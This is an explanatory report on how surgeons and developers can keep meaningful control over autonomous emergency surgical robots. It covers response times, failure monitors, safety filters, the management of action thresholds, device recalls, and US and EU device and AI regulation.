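In the 13 seconds before undocking, the participants noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do, but the case was unusually easy. Everyone in the room knew what fibrillation looks like and how to respond, and in the first round the participants also learned on entering that they would be practising resuscitation. A surgeon who suspects that a robot has chosen the wrong vessel has to judge the robot's decision as well as the patient's condition, which will normally take longer.

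With practice, the average time to compressions fell from 58 seconds in the first round to 32 in the third. Undocking itself got no faster, but the teams started it sooner and lost less time afterwards.

Bleeding is harder to treat in time than cardiac arrest because somebody also has to reach the vessel, which may mean opening the abdomen. If a team needs 13 seconds to react and 31 to undock the robot, a patient bleeding at a hypothetical litre a minute would lose about 0.7 litres before the first incision. That is more than a third of the loss Willis considers lethal.

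There are few timings for this situation. *Development and Clinical Deployment of the Systematic Urgent Team Response* describes a rehearsal of massive bleeding during robotic surgery with 29 staff, but the organisers did not record how long the tasks took. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes how Zattoni and colleagues cut the time to conversion by 55% over the course of 20 simulated emergency conversions to open surgery. Slower conversions also had more errors, most of which came from not having a fixed sequence of tasks.

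A surgeon sitting at a console could take over the robot's instruments directly, without undocking the robot. The nearest thing to a measurement of this is a driving experiment. Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, turned a da Vinci console into a driving simulator for 15 licensed drivers. The drivers typed a phone message with their heads outside the console until an alarm sounded, three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. They took control an average of 2.7 seconds after the alarm in runs without a collision and 2.8 seconds after it in runs with one.

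Taking the controls quickly therefore made little difference. In the last two of the four scenarios, drivers who understood the scene better had fewer collisions. When one false alarm occurred, only 60% of drivers realised that the automation had caused it. The experiment gives a rough idea of how quickly a distracted person can understand a situation and take the controls at a console, but taking over a half-finished operation is a different task.

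In another driving study, 26 people in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when nothing was urgent, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, links faster takeovers to urgent situations and to alerts that people can hear or feel, and slower takeovers to handheld devices. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, covering 51 studies, estimates that takeover alerts reduce takeover time by about 65%.

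The advice about alerts probably applies to surgeons too, but drivers' response times don't. A driver can brake almost by reflex, whereas a surgeon first has to work out what the robot is holding. Many driving studies also measure only the time until the driver first touches the controls, which is before the driver understands the situation. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that average times hide the slow drivers, who are the ones likely to crash.

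### Seeing that the robot is wrong

If the robot makes an error with high confidence, no alarm will sound, so a person has to notice the error, which is difficult in an operating room. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* describes surgeons who become immersed in the console and lose track of the room, while bedside staff with less to do may disengage.

Experience can also delay an intervention. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people watched a robot move around mapped spaces and stepped in when they thought it was failing. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stalling near a wall. More experienced operators knew its behaviour and gave it longer to solve the problem itself. Waiting is sensible when a robot is stuck at a wall, but a surgeon who waits as long for a robot treating a bleed may step in too late to help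 the patient.

Some errors are hard to see however long the surgeon looks, and a supervisor who can't see an error lacks meaningful human control even if the patient can wait. For example, a robot that works from a scan must align the scan with the patient's body, and a bad alignment puts every later movement in the wrong place. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, summarise their earlier experiments on checking such alignments by eye in spine surgery. People distinguished larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough to be a reliable safeguard. An automatic check that Cho and colleagues also review failed in over 6% of cases.

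A surgeon does not have to notice that a robot is in difficulty if the robot can detect it. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) had a da Vinci research robot move pieces of chicken and beef into a required shape. Five versions of the same neural network each proposed the next movement. How much the proposals differed predicted failure poorly, but the change in that difference over the first steps predicted it well, so the researchers based the handover threshold on the change.

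Alone, the robot would have succeeded in 19 of 40 trials. With the handover rule, the robot and its human helper together succeeded in 38. When the rule used only disagreement about position, the robot called for help in 19 of the 21 trials where it needed it and in 4 of the 19 where it didn't. That is more than half the trials, so the 95% success rate depends heavily on someone being available. The trials also used dead tissue, which gets no worse while the robot waits for an answer.

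### When stopping harms the patient

Suppose the bedside robot halts with a clamp half closed on a bleeding artery. The artery keeps bleeding, and the robot's arm blocks the spot where a surgeon would put a finger or another clamp. The patient may be worse off than if the robot had never started or had been allowed to finish.

Surgical teams already face a version of this problem when they undock a robot in a crisis. In *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) sought agreement among 52 people who work with surgical robots, mostly surgeons and first assistants. Two thirds had been through at least one emergency undocking. All 40 who voted on the question agreed that an arm controlling a bleed should stay in place until the team can control the bleeding another way. But all 42 voters wanted the instruments out immediately if the team can't control the bleeding,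 or if the patient's heart or breathing is failing.

The panelists agreed least about whether the surgeon should stop operating as soon as the team decides to undock, even if the patient is still bleeding; 83% said yes. They voted on the individual steps but never on their order, so the researchers chose the order themselves when they built a sequence from the votes.

These rules assume that a surgeon is controlling the robot. The surgeon tells the team which arm is holding the bleed, and the bedside staff remove nothing until the surgeon tells them to. With an autonomous robot, perhaps nobody in the room knows which arm that is. The robot would have to announce it and update the announcement as it works.

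Engineers call a condition in which a machine can wait without causing further harm a safe state. The bedside robot needs a different one for each stage of the treatment:

- Before it touches the vessel, it can withdraw.
- While it is pressing on the vessel, it should keep pressing, within its force limit.
- With the clamp half closed, the right response depends on why it is stopping. If a fault is about to disable the robot, closing the clamp is probably best. If the surgeon pressed stop because it is the wrong artery, closing the clamp is the worst thing it could do.

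A single stop button can't distinguish the last two cases. The surgeon needs separate controls for "hold" and "let go", and staff have to practise with both.

A safe state also has to survive a loss of power. In *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI*, 7 of 25 staff at a Brazilian hospital said they had encountered emergency undocking, mainly because of power failures and system instability. A clamp that needs a motor to stay shut will open when the power fails, so it should lock mechanically. Someone must then be able to release it by hand, and Ryan and colleagues' panel unanimously wanted manual release tools within reach.

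The robot also cannot hold a vessel indefinitely, because pressure that stops a bleed may starve the tissue beyond it. When the robot hands over, it should report which vessel it is holding, for how long, and the likely effect of releasing it. It must also be clear who is taking over. Marano, Barone and colleagues (2026) argue in *The robotic PIANO* that a capable function remains unsafe if nobody knows who may override it or who is responsible for the rescue. They warn that an arrangement that works in planned dissection may fail during a haemorrhage or after a fault. Their framework is untested, but the warning is consistent with the Dresden simulations, where only a third of the teams properly announced the emergency in the first round.

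### Automation bias and loss of skill

A surgeon with plenty of time may still accept a wrong decision because a machine made it. The clearest measurements of this tendency, called automation bias, come from diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

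Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, received written cases with advice from a language model. Those given advice with deliberate errors in half the cases averaged 73%, compared with 85% for those given correct advice.

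Neither experiment involved surgery or decisions made within seconds. Still, a surgeon who has ten seconds to approve a robot's plan is less likely to spot an error than a doctor reading a case at a desk, and a surgeon whose robot is usually right will learn to agree with it. Requiring approval doesn't solve this, because if the surgeon approves nearly everything, the patient bears the risk of the delay and gets little protection in return.

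Over time, supervisors may also lose the skills they need to take over. The most discussed evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), in which Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

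This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. In the second period, examinations with the software found adenomas in about 25% of cases, also less often than unassisted examinations had before. Loss of skill alone doesn't easily explain this, which suggests that the workload or the patients had changed too. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose an ability. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point things out.

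Either explanation would be a problem for a surgeon who supervises a robot, because the robot does the routine work that maintains surgeons' skills and hands over the cases it can't manage. The obvious remedy is regular practice, both in simulators and by operating without the robot's autonomous functions. In Dresden, the teams were still faster than before in the third round, three to five months after the second. That is encouraging for emergency drills, but nobody knows how much practice surgeons would need to stay skilled at repairing a torn artery.

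### Supervising from a distance

A remote surgeon sees the operation after a delay, and the surgeon's commands take time to reach the robot. If the two delays total half a second, an instrument moving at 10 millimetres per second travels 5 millimetres before a stop command can take effect, even if the surgeon reacts instantly.

Distance alone does not necessarily cause such a delay. In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a dedicated link, and Marescaux, Leroy and colleagues reported an average delay of 155 milliseconds in *Transatlantic robot-assisted telesurgery*. In *Determination of the latency effects on surgical performance* (2014), Xu, Perez and colleagues had medical students use a surgical simulator with longer delays. They considered delays of up to 200 milliseconds ideal and 300 milliseconds suitable. The work became tiring at 400 to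 500 milliseconds and very difficult from 800 milliseconds.

These limits apply to a surgeon who is moving the instruments. Delay matters much less when the surgeon only approves or vetoes the robot's decisions, since half a second adds little to the thirty seconds the surgeon may need to read the scan. A connection that is too slow for remote surgery can therefore be good enough for remote supervision, provided the picture is clear. But a surgeon on such a connection can't operate in the robot's place, so if the surgeon vetoes what the robot is about to do, somebody on site has to take over.

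If the link to the surgeon fails, a robot that needs approval will wait while the patient goes untreated, whereas a robot that gives the surgeon a veto will take silence as consent and proceed, even though the surgeon may have been trying to stop it. The robot should therefore check the connection continuously and distinguish a lost link from a surgeon who has seen the plan and not objected. When the link is lost, the robot must follow a rule set in advance, such as holding pressure for a fixed time and then treating if its estimate is above a stricter action threshold.

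If the link fails while a remote surgeon is controlling the robot manually, the robot needs a safe state to enter and someone must be there to care for the patient. Ryan and colleagues' panel agreed unanimously that a suitably trained bedside assistant may open the abdomen and pack it to slow the bleeding before the surgeon has scrubbed in. A hospital that relies on a surgeon in another city would need such an assistant. A battlefield medic without surgical training could not fill the role.

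### Which oversight works at which speed

Four designs for human supervision are available: approval of each step, a veto within a short window, one person supervising several robots, and review afterwards. Whether they give a person real control depends mostly on *D*, the longest delay the patient can bear. The table assumes that the surgeon can see what the robot sees, and its time bands are rough estimates based on the timings above.

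| Design | Patient can wait many minutes | Patient can wait about a minute | Patient can wait a few seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | Real | Real for one simple decision, if the surgeon is already watching | Treatment comes too late |
| Veto within a window | Real | Real if the surgeon is already watching | Nominal |
| One person, several robots | Real if calls are rare and each robot can hold safely | Mostly nominal | Nominal |
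| Review afterwards | No control over this patient | No control over this patient | No control over this patient |

Approval suits stroke and the slower bleeds that DARPA has in mind for MASH, if a surgeon is reachable. Even in these cases, requiring approval for every step is probably a mistake. The gallbladder procedure that SRT-H performed has 17 steps, so at thirty seconds each, the approvals would take eight and a half minutes. It makes more sense for the surgeon to approve the plan once and then only the irreversible steps.

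A veto saves time when the robot is right, because the robot can prepare its next movement while the surgeon thinks. But a veto can also more easily become a formality, because a developer can speed up treatment by shortening the time the surgeon has to object. The surgeon will then appear to be in control until they need to stop the robot and don't have enough time.

One surgeon can supervise several robots only if they rarely need help at the same time. Suppose one surgeon supervises five robots and each needs attention 10% of the time, independently of the others. When one of them calls, there is about a 34% chance that at least one of the other four needs attention too. After an explosion with many casualties, many robots would call at once, so that chance would be much higher. Thompson and colleagues also count false alarms as a possible cause of failure, because an unnecessary call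 may distract the supervisor from another patient.

Review afterwards can't help the patient being treated, but it is the only one of the four designs that works equally well however fast the robot acts. Reviewers can find that an action threshold is too low or that the robot keeps misreading a certain injury, and correcting these faults can protect later patients.

For bleeds that kill quickly, the most promising approach is to give the surgeon more time. The robot could press on the vessel on its own, since pressure is fairly easy to undo, and wait for approval before it cuts or seals anything. If pressing slows the bleeding enough, a patient who had ten seconds may have several minutes, and the surgeon would have time to veto the robot's next step or even to approve it first. This won't work for a bleed the robot can't reach or compress. Only a preset threshold is fast enough for those,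 and whether people may give up the veto altogether is an ethical question.

A developer who relies on a surgeon's veto should at least test it in a simulator, by having the robot make a wrong decision without warning and timing how long surgeons take to block it. The veto window should then be long enough for the slower surgeons, because a window set to the average time would be too short for about half of them.

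## How can developers keep control of thresholds once a robot is in use?

Setting a threshold in advance is the only form of human control fast enough for the quickest bleeds. It keeps working only while the robot uses the value the developer tested, on patients like those in the tests. Hospitals change settings, developers update software and sensors wear out, so developers have to keep managing the threshold after the sale.

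### Fixed, bounded or adaptive

A developer can fix the action threshold for every robot, let clinicians adjust it within bounds, or let the software adjust it as data come in.

Fixed thresholds, like those in public defibrillators, make it easier to collect evidence. If fifty hospitals each treat 20 patients a year at the same threshold, the developer can study 1,000 comparable patients after one year, instead of 20 per threshold if every hospital chooses its own. Fixed thresholds also help supervisors who work at more than one hospital. A surgeon who learns at one hospital how doubtful a case has to be before the robot calls will misread the lack of a call at a second hospital if the robot there calls less readily. However, the earlier calculations showed that no single threshold suits both a hospital with a surgeon on call and a remote clinic.

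Bounded thresholds, like those physicians program into implanted defibrillators, let clinicians use what they know about their patients and staff, but they also allow misuse. A night team tired of unnecessary calls could relax the handover threshold until the robot hardly ever calls them, and whoever changed the setting may never meet the patient it harms.

It would probably be better for the hospital to enter facts, such as how long its surgeons take to respond, instead of thresholds. The robot would then calculate the action threshold from that delay and a ratio of benefit to harm that is the same at every hospital. A hospital could still enter a response time shorter than the real one, but the developer can compare it with the times in the robot's logs.

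Adaptive thresholds can follow changes in the patients without waiting for the next software release. They are risky because the robot learns from the results of its own decisions. If the software counted every treated survivor as a success, including those who would have lived without treatment, it would overrate treatment and lower its threshold. It would then treat more patients who didn't need it and count their survival as success too.

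Learning from surgeons has a similar gap. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) describes a robot that returns control to the surgeon in unfamiliar situations, and suggests training it further on the surgeon's corrections. But those corrections come only from cases where the robot was uncertain, so it would learn nothing about the errors it makes confidently. For an emergency robot, it is safer if software only proposes a new threshold and the developer decides whether to adopt it, between operations and after testing.

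### Robots that have no threshold to set

Many research robots learn by imitating demonstrations. A neural network receives camera images several times a second and outputs the instruments' next few movements. It may never calculate a probability that the patient is bleeding, in which case the developer has no threshold to lower from 0.90 to 0.80. To make the robot more cautious, the developer would have to retrain it on different demonstrations, which could also change how it holds a needle or approaches a vessel.

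The remedy is to put explicit thresholds around the network:

1. A separate detector estimates the probability that the patient needs treatment. The network cannot move the instruments until that estimate passes the action threshold.
2. While the network is in control, a monitor keeps calculating a score for how uncertain or abnormal the situation is.
3. If the score passes the handover threshold, the monitor blocks the next movement, slows the robot or hands over to a person.
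4. Stop limits on force and position apply to every movement, whatever the detector and the monitor have calculated.

Surgical robots on the market do not yet adjust their autonomy to the software's confidence. Cho and colleagues list such robots as a future need and report that in orthopaedics and neurosurgery the surgeon still has to turn an AI suggestion into a command.

#### A monitor that looks for abnormal movement

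*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested such a monitor on four tasks. Two were simulated (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post), and a da Vinci research robot performed the other two (pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt, a small tube). The monitor learned from successful demonstrations to predict what the camera should show shortly after a given series of commands. Its score measures how much the real image differs from that prediction.

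The researchers used conformal prediction to set the threshold for each task at the highest score in 19 successful runs. If a new successful run resembles those 19, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of causing a false alarm. The method needs no examples of failure, but it doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will miss, so developers can only find that out by testing.

The researchers compared the monitor with several alternatives, including an adaptation of the disagreement measure that Thompson and colleagues used on chicken and beef. They also asked a small general-purpose AI model to judge the video.

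| Monitor | Failures caught, of 320 | False alarms, of 80 successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, camera on the robot's wrist | 306 (95.6%) | 2 (2.5%) |
| Same monitor, fixed camera | 148 (46.2%) | 0 |
| Disagreement between networks | 103 (32.2%) | 2 (2.5%) |
| General-purpose AI model, wrist camera | 57 (17.8%) | 13 (16.2%) |

The 95.6% detection rate somewhat overstates the monitor's performance, because the researchers caused 230 of the failures themselves, for example by making the gripper open or adding blood to the image. The monitor caught nearly all of those but missed 11 of the 90 failures that the robot produced unaided, about one in eight. Nine of the 14 missed failures were misalignments, where the robot moved normally but towards slightly the wrong place. This is worrying because a robot that smoothly clamps the wrong artery would be making the same kind of error.

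On average, an alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. An instrument moving at 10 millimetres per second would travel about a centimetre in that time. The researchers measured the delay by replaying recorded runs, so nobody knows how often an alarm would have come early enough to prevent harm.

An earlier monitor left even less time to react, an average of 57 milliseconds during suturing (*Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, 2020). No surgeon can respond that fast, so such a monitor has to stop the robot on its own and call someone afterwards.

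A threshold that works for one task may fail for another. Thompson and colleagues set a threshold using 30 trials on chicken, and it worked on beef without adjustment. When they applied it to a task with two robot arms, the threshold based on position triggered calls for help in 7 of 10 trials, although only one trial required help. A second threshold, based on rotation, made no errors in the same trials. The researchers' formula for choosing a threshold counts 20 false alarms as one missed failure if one false alarm in 20 distracts the supervisor enough to cause a failure elsewhere.

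#### Hard limits underneath

A monitor can miss an error, so the robot also needs limits that do not depend on recognising one. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, put a safety filter between a learned network and the robot. The filter works with a quantity *b* that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge, such as the distance to a vessel the robot must not touch. It allows a movement only if

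d*b*/d*t* ≥ −*γb*

where *γ* is a constant. In other words, the closer the instrument gets, the more slowly it may approach. With *γ* at 2 per second, an instrument 10 millimetres from the vessel may approach at up to 20 millimetres per second, an instrument 1 millimetre away at up to 2, and an instrument at the edge not at all. When the network proposes a movement that is too fast, the filter substitutes the closest permitted one.

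Hu and colleagues report almost no violations in simulation and on a da Vinci research robot. The mathematical guarantee depends on an accurate model of how the robot moves. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) adds that such filters need at least one feasible movement. If a swelling organ pushes into the space around the instrument, every available movement may break some limit.

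The forbidden region also has to be in the right place, which depends on the alignment between scan and patient that Cho and colleagues found so hard to check. Hu and colleagues' filter also keeps the robot close to positions recorded in demonstrations, because its model is unreliable elsewhere. In an emergency, this limit could stop the robot from reaching an artery that a pool of blood has displaced.

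Developers also have to decide whether the limits apply to the surgeon. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies them after combining the person's command with the robot's, so neither can exceed them. This is sensible in routine work, but a surgeon may need to press harder than the developer's limit to stop a massive bleed. The surgeon should be able to deliberately lift the force limit with a separate control, and the robot should record when this happens.

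### The life of a threshold change

Suppose the logs of the imaginary bedside robot show that surgeons respond more slowly than the developer assumed, so patients lose a fifth of the benefit of treatment by waiting instead of a tenth. For a surgeon who is right 90% of the time, the action threshold from the earlier formula then falls from 0.32 to 0.24. The slower response is a good reason to change the threshold, and the developer should write that reason down before testing, so that nobody can choose one afterwards to fit the results.

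The developer first applies the new threshold to recorded scans. Only patients with estimates between 0.24 and 0.32 would get different treatment. If 120 of the 3,000 recorded patients are in this range and the estimates are well calibrated, about 34 of them should have been bleeding. If only 12 were, the software overestimates the risk in this range, and the change would do more harm than good.

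Next, robots in hospitals calculate what they would do at 0.24 while still acting at 0.32. This silent running can reveal problems that old recordings miss, such as those caused by a new scanner or by staff who hold the probe differently. But it is slow. If 4% of patients fall in the affected range, a hospital with 100 suitable patients a year provides four useful cases. It is also less informative when the developer wants to raise a threshold, because the robot is already treating the patients in question and nobody sees how they would have done without treatment.

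The developer then decides which results would stop the release and releases the change to a few hospitals, preferably ones with a surgeon in the building. These hospitals will treat too few patients to rule out rare injuries. Their results will also be weak evidence about remote clinics, where surgeons take longer to respond and the robot decides more often by itself.

Each robot needs a record of its threshold, the software version that calculates the estimate, the data used for calibration, the reason for any change to the threshold and the person who approved it. The threshold and software version must be recorded together because an estimate of 0.24 from a new version may correspond to a different risk from 0.24 in the old one. Developers can also use version records to identify which machines need correcting. According to the FDA, Philips sent out correction notices for a patient monitor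 in April 2025, and one fault, inaccurate statements about heart rhythm, affected only software older than a certain version.

If a threshold change goes wrong, the developer should be able to restore the old threshold and its matching software together, between patients rather than during an operation. That requires an earlier version known to be safe. In July 2026, DePuy Synthes told hospitals to immediately quarantine 29 robotic stations for knee surgery because faulty software could move the arm unintentionally. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Velys Enabling Tech RoboticAssist Station* (2026) lists the cause as still under investigation. A hospital can postpone a knee operation, but a remote clinic that has to quarantine its only emergency robot needs another way to treat bleeding.

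In the United States, a predetermined change control plan may let a developer make some of these changes without a new application.

### Watching for drift

A threshold can become wrong even if nobody changes it, for example if a hospital starts receiving more car-crash victims or a worn probe produces fainter images. The most direct check is to compare the robot's estimates with later diagnoses, but the diagnoses can take weeks and may never arrive for patients who move to another hospital. The developer should therefore also track figures that are available immediately, such as how often the robot treats, calls a surgeon or reaches a stop limit.

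These checks also need thresholds. If the robot normally calls a surgeon for 10% of patients, a hospital with 60 patients a month should expect about six calls. Twelve or more would occur by chance in about 1.5% of months. An alert at twelve calls would give one hospital a false warning roughly every six years, but a developer who monitors 100 hospitals would get one or two a month. A sudden fall in calls should also trigger an alert, since it may mean that the monitor has stopped working.

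An alert shows only that something has changed. To find the cause, the developer needs an event log with the scan, the estimate, the thresholds in force, the robot's action and any human intervention. Marano and colleagues suggest recording when control passes between people and automated functions and how long each handover takes. Storing the original scan matters most, because corrected software can then analyse it again. A battlefield robot may have no connection for days, so it has to keep the log on board.

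### Access rights and tampering

Only some of the people with access to the robot should be able to change its thresholds. One reasonable arrangement is for the developer to set the bounds, two authorised people at the hospital to choose a value within them, and the treating surgeon to adjust that value for one patient. Service technicians could read the settings but not change them.

A setting for one patient should expire before the robot is used on the next, but the robot must not replace it with a default without alerting staff. The FDA has recorded such a fault in MONARCH, a robot for examining the airways. If the software restarted after staff had chosen the patient's right side but before they loaded the instrument, the setting reverted to the left, and the arm could then hit the patient or the breathing tube. The manufacturer warned its customers in January 2026. After a restart,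 an emergency robot should either restore the confirmed setting or prompt staff to enter it again.

To prevent tampering, the developer can sign each set of thresholds cryptographically, so that the robot rejects any file without a valid signature. Monitoring the robot's motion is not enough. The 2020 monitor could detect attacks that changed the motion, but if an attacker lowered the action threshold from 0.32 to 0.05, the robot would still move normally while treating many more patients who didn't need it. If the signature check fails during an emergency, the robot should use the last set of thresholds that passed, since shutting down could also kill the patient.

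### Two faults that lasted for years

Braemar, a Philips subsidiary, runs software that processes heart recordings from outpatients' wearable monitors and passes suspicious episodes to a technician, who decides whether to notify the doctor. From July 2022 to July 2024, one analysis step was switched off, so some episodes never reached a technician, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024).

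Some of these episodes met the criteria for notifying a doctor, including episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a potentially dangerous fast heart rhythm, that the algorithm had correctly flagged. The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* mentions 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault, although such reports do not prove that the fault caused them. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

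Philips' *Statement On Mobile Cardiac Telemetry (MCT) Service and Event Diagnostic Service Recall* (2025) says the company found the problem by monitoring products in use. It describes a configuration problem that needed no software update, while FDA attributes it to "use error". Doctors received letters on 18 December 2024, nearly two and a half years after the first missed episodes. MedTech Dive, citing FDA's database, dated the start of the recall to 20 November. Because the recordings still existed, Philips could offer to reanalyse them, but doctors had to request this for their patients. FDA's record still lists the recall as open.

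The other fault concerned the da Vinci surgical robot. In 2022 its maker, Intuitive, began a field correction because screws in some instrument arms were failing, and it introduced a test for bent ones. The test did not show technicians whether an arm had passed or failed, so arms that failed stayed in use. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026) records that Intuitive told hospitals in November 2025 to stop using the affected systems. The record covers 219 units and does not explain how Intuitive discovered the mistake.

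In both faults, a safeguard existed but its result did not reach the person who should have acted on it. FDA does not attribute either fault to a badly chosen threshold. Developers can check for undelivered results by regularly sending a known bad case, such as a recording of a dangerous rhythm, through the whole system and confirming that somebody receives the alert. For Braemar's software, even a weekly count of the episodes reaching technicians might have revealed the problem much sooner.

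### What an automated function should declare

Hospitals can use a robot within its limits only if they know what those limits are. Marano and colleagues list seven things that each automated function should declare. For the bedside robot, the entries might look like this, with the thresholds added as an eighth:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Adults with suspected bleeding from listed abdominal vessels; not pregnant |
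| Required conditions | Clear ultrasound image, working force sensor, someone present who can release the clamp by hand |
| Uncertainty | Probability of bleeding, with calibration results for each group of patients |
| Handover plan | Call the surgeon on duty and keep pressing; what to do if nobody answers within a minute |
| Failure modes | May mistake an old injury for a fresh bleed; clamp may stop half closed |
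| Override rights | Surgeon may veto or take over; nurse may stop the robot |
| Accountable supervisor | A named surgeon for each shift |
| Thresholds | Action threshold 0.24, with software version and date of approval |

The robot can check some of these entries itself. For example, it can refuse to start if the force sensor is broken. It may be unable to tell that a patient is pregnant, so the declaration should also specify who has to check. If a patient arrives unconscious and alone, some entries will remain unknown, so the developer has to decide in advance whether the robot may proceed without them.

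### When a case falls outside the plan

Suppose a robot that its developer tested only on single bleeds treats a patient with two torn arteries. The robot finds one tear, estimates a 0.97 probability of bleeding and closes the artery, which raises the pressure behind the other tear and makes it bleed faster. The patient is dying even though the estimate was above the action threshold, the monitor detected no abnormal movements and the force stayed within its limit.

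The developer can do nothing about this during the operation. Nobody at the company knows the case is happening, and even if someone did, a new threshold sent mid-operation would be untested. If the monitor raises an alarm, the robot can only fall back on a response the developer chose with other patients in mind. The log may help the developer protect later patients.

As a precaution, developers can have the robot check the result of the treatment as well as how it performed the treatment. If the patient's blood pressure keeps falling after the robot has reported that the bleeding has stopped, something is wrong, whether a second tear, a slipped clamp or something nobody has thought of. The robot can then call for help without having identified the cause, but someone with the skill to find it still has to answer the call.

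## What do medical device and AI laws require?

Neither US nor EU law sets an action threshold for a surgical robot. The developer chooses the value and must explain why it is acceptable, test it, give people a way to intervene, control later changes and report injuries. Both legal systems already require extensive evidence for an emergency robot that acts alone, but their rules on human control are vaguer. The most explicit of these rules, in the EU's AI Act, will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

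### Routes to market

In the United States, the FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices, such as bandages, need no review. Class II devices usually go through the 510(k) process, in which the developer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called its predicate. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, the developer can make a De Novo request, and the FDA then creates a category that later devices can use. Class III devices carry the highest risk and need premarket approval. To get it, the developer must show that the device itself is safe and effective.

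Surgical robots have mostly reached the market by the easier routes. Of the 49 that Lee and colleagues graded, 44 went through 510(k) and five through De Novo. Only 19 had clinical test data, including all three robots at level 3 and 13 of the 42 at level 1. The FDA may therefore expect more evidence for robots that do more, although three robots are too few to tell.

*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) warns that the 510(k) process allows "predicate creep", where developers add significant features to a device while still claiming equivalence to an older one. A robot that holds a clamp could become the predicate for one that closes the clamp on command, and that robot could become the predicate for one that suggests when to close it. But 510(k) requires the new device to have the same intended use as its predicate, and its technology must not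 raise different questions of safety. A robot that decides for itself whether to close the clamp would almost certainly raise such questions.

Lee and colleagues mention speculation that robots at levels 4 and 5 will be class III. This is quite likely, judging by the devices that already decide alone. SEDASYS needed premarket approval, and the FDA requires it for both public and implantable defibrillators. The imaginary bedside robot would be riskier than any of these devices, because it would decide whether to treat a bleed and then enter the abdomen.

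EU law is clearer on this question. Under the Medical Device Regulation, independent organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices. The regulation's Rule 22 puts a treatment device in class III, the highest-risk class, if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient, as in closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators. A bedside robot that acts when its estimate crosses a threshold fits that description, but the rule would not cover one that only reported its estimate to a surgeon.

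The AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in any medical device that needs a notified body's assessment. The amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028, and this date covers the bedside robot. The duties apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to a list of sensitive uses in the Act itself. That list includes emergency triage of patients, so a developer whose software also ranks casualties for treatment should prepare for the earlier date.

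In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the medical device rules that would also move devices to a different part of the AI Act's annex. Most of the Act's high-risk duties would then no longer apply to devices directly, and the Commission would write corresponding requirements into device law. Parliament and the Council both have to agree, and there seems to be no adopted text yet. Until one is adopted, developers have to plan for the current rules.

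The United Kingdom's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 have no category for autonomous robots. China comes closer to regulating autonomy. Its device regulator's 2021 classification guidance puts AI software in the highest class if it supports medical decisions with an algorithm that is not yet well established. China's 2022 rules on online medical care also forbid AI from replacing the doctor. These rules cover remote consultations rather than operating rooms, but they would hinder a service in which a robot diagnosed patients remotely without a doctor.

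### Justifying the number

Developers mainly justify a threshold using ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. It requires them to identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and severe each harm is, and compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk that they wrote down in advance. They must then reduce the risks, weigh what remains against the benefits, and keep checking the analysis after the device is on the market.

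For an action threshold of 0.24, the analysis would have to cover at least two errors, needless interventions and missed bleeds. The developer can't reduce both just by changing the threshold. ISO 14971 does not specify how many needless interventions are acceptable for each bleed treated. It leaves that judgment about benefit and harm to the developer but requires the developer to record it, when it might otherwise stay hidden in the software.

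The standard also ranks the ways to reduce a risk, with safer design first, protective measures such as a force limit second, and warnings and training last. A developer who could make the robot press on a vessel before cutting it should therefore do that rather than rely on an instruction telling the surgeon to watch closely. This ranking is probably more useful for an emergency robot than any general requirement for supervision, because it relies least on the surgeon, who has the least time to act.

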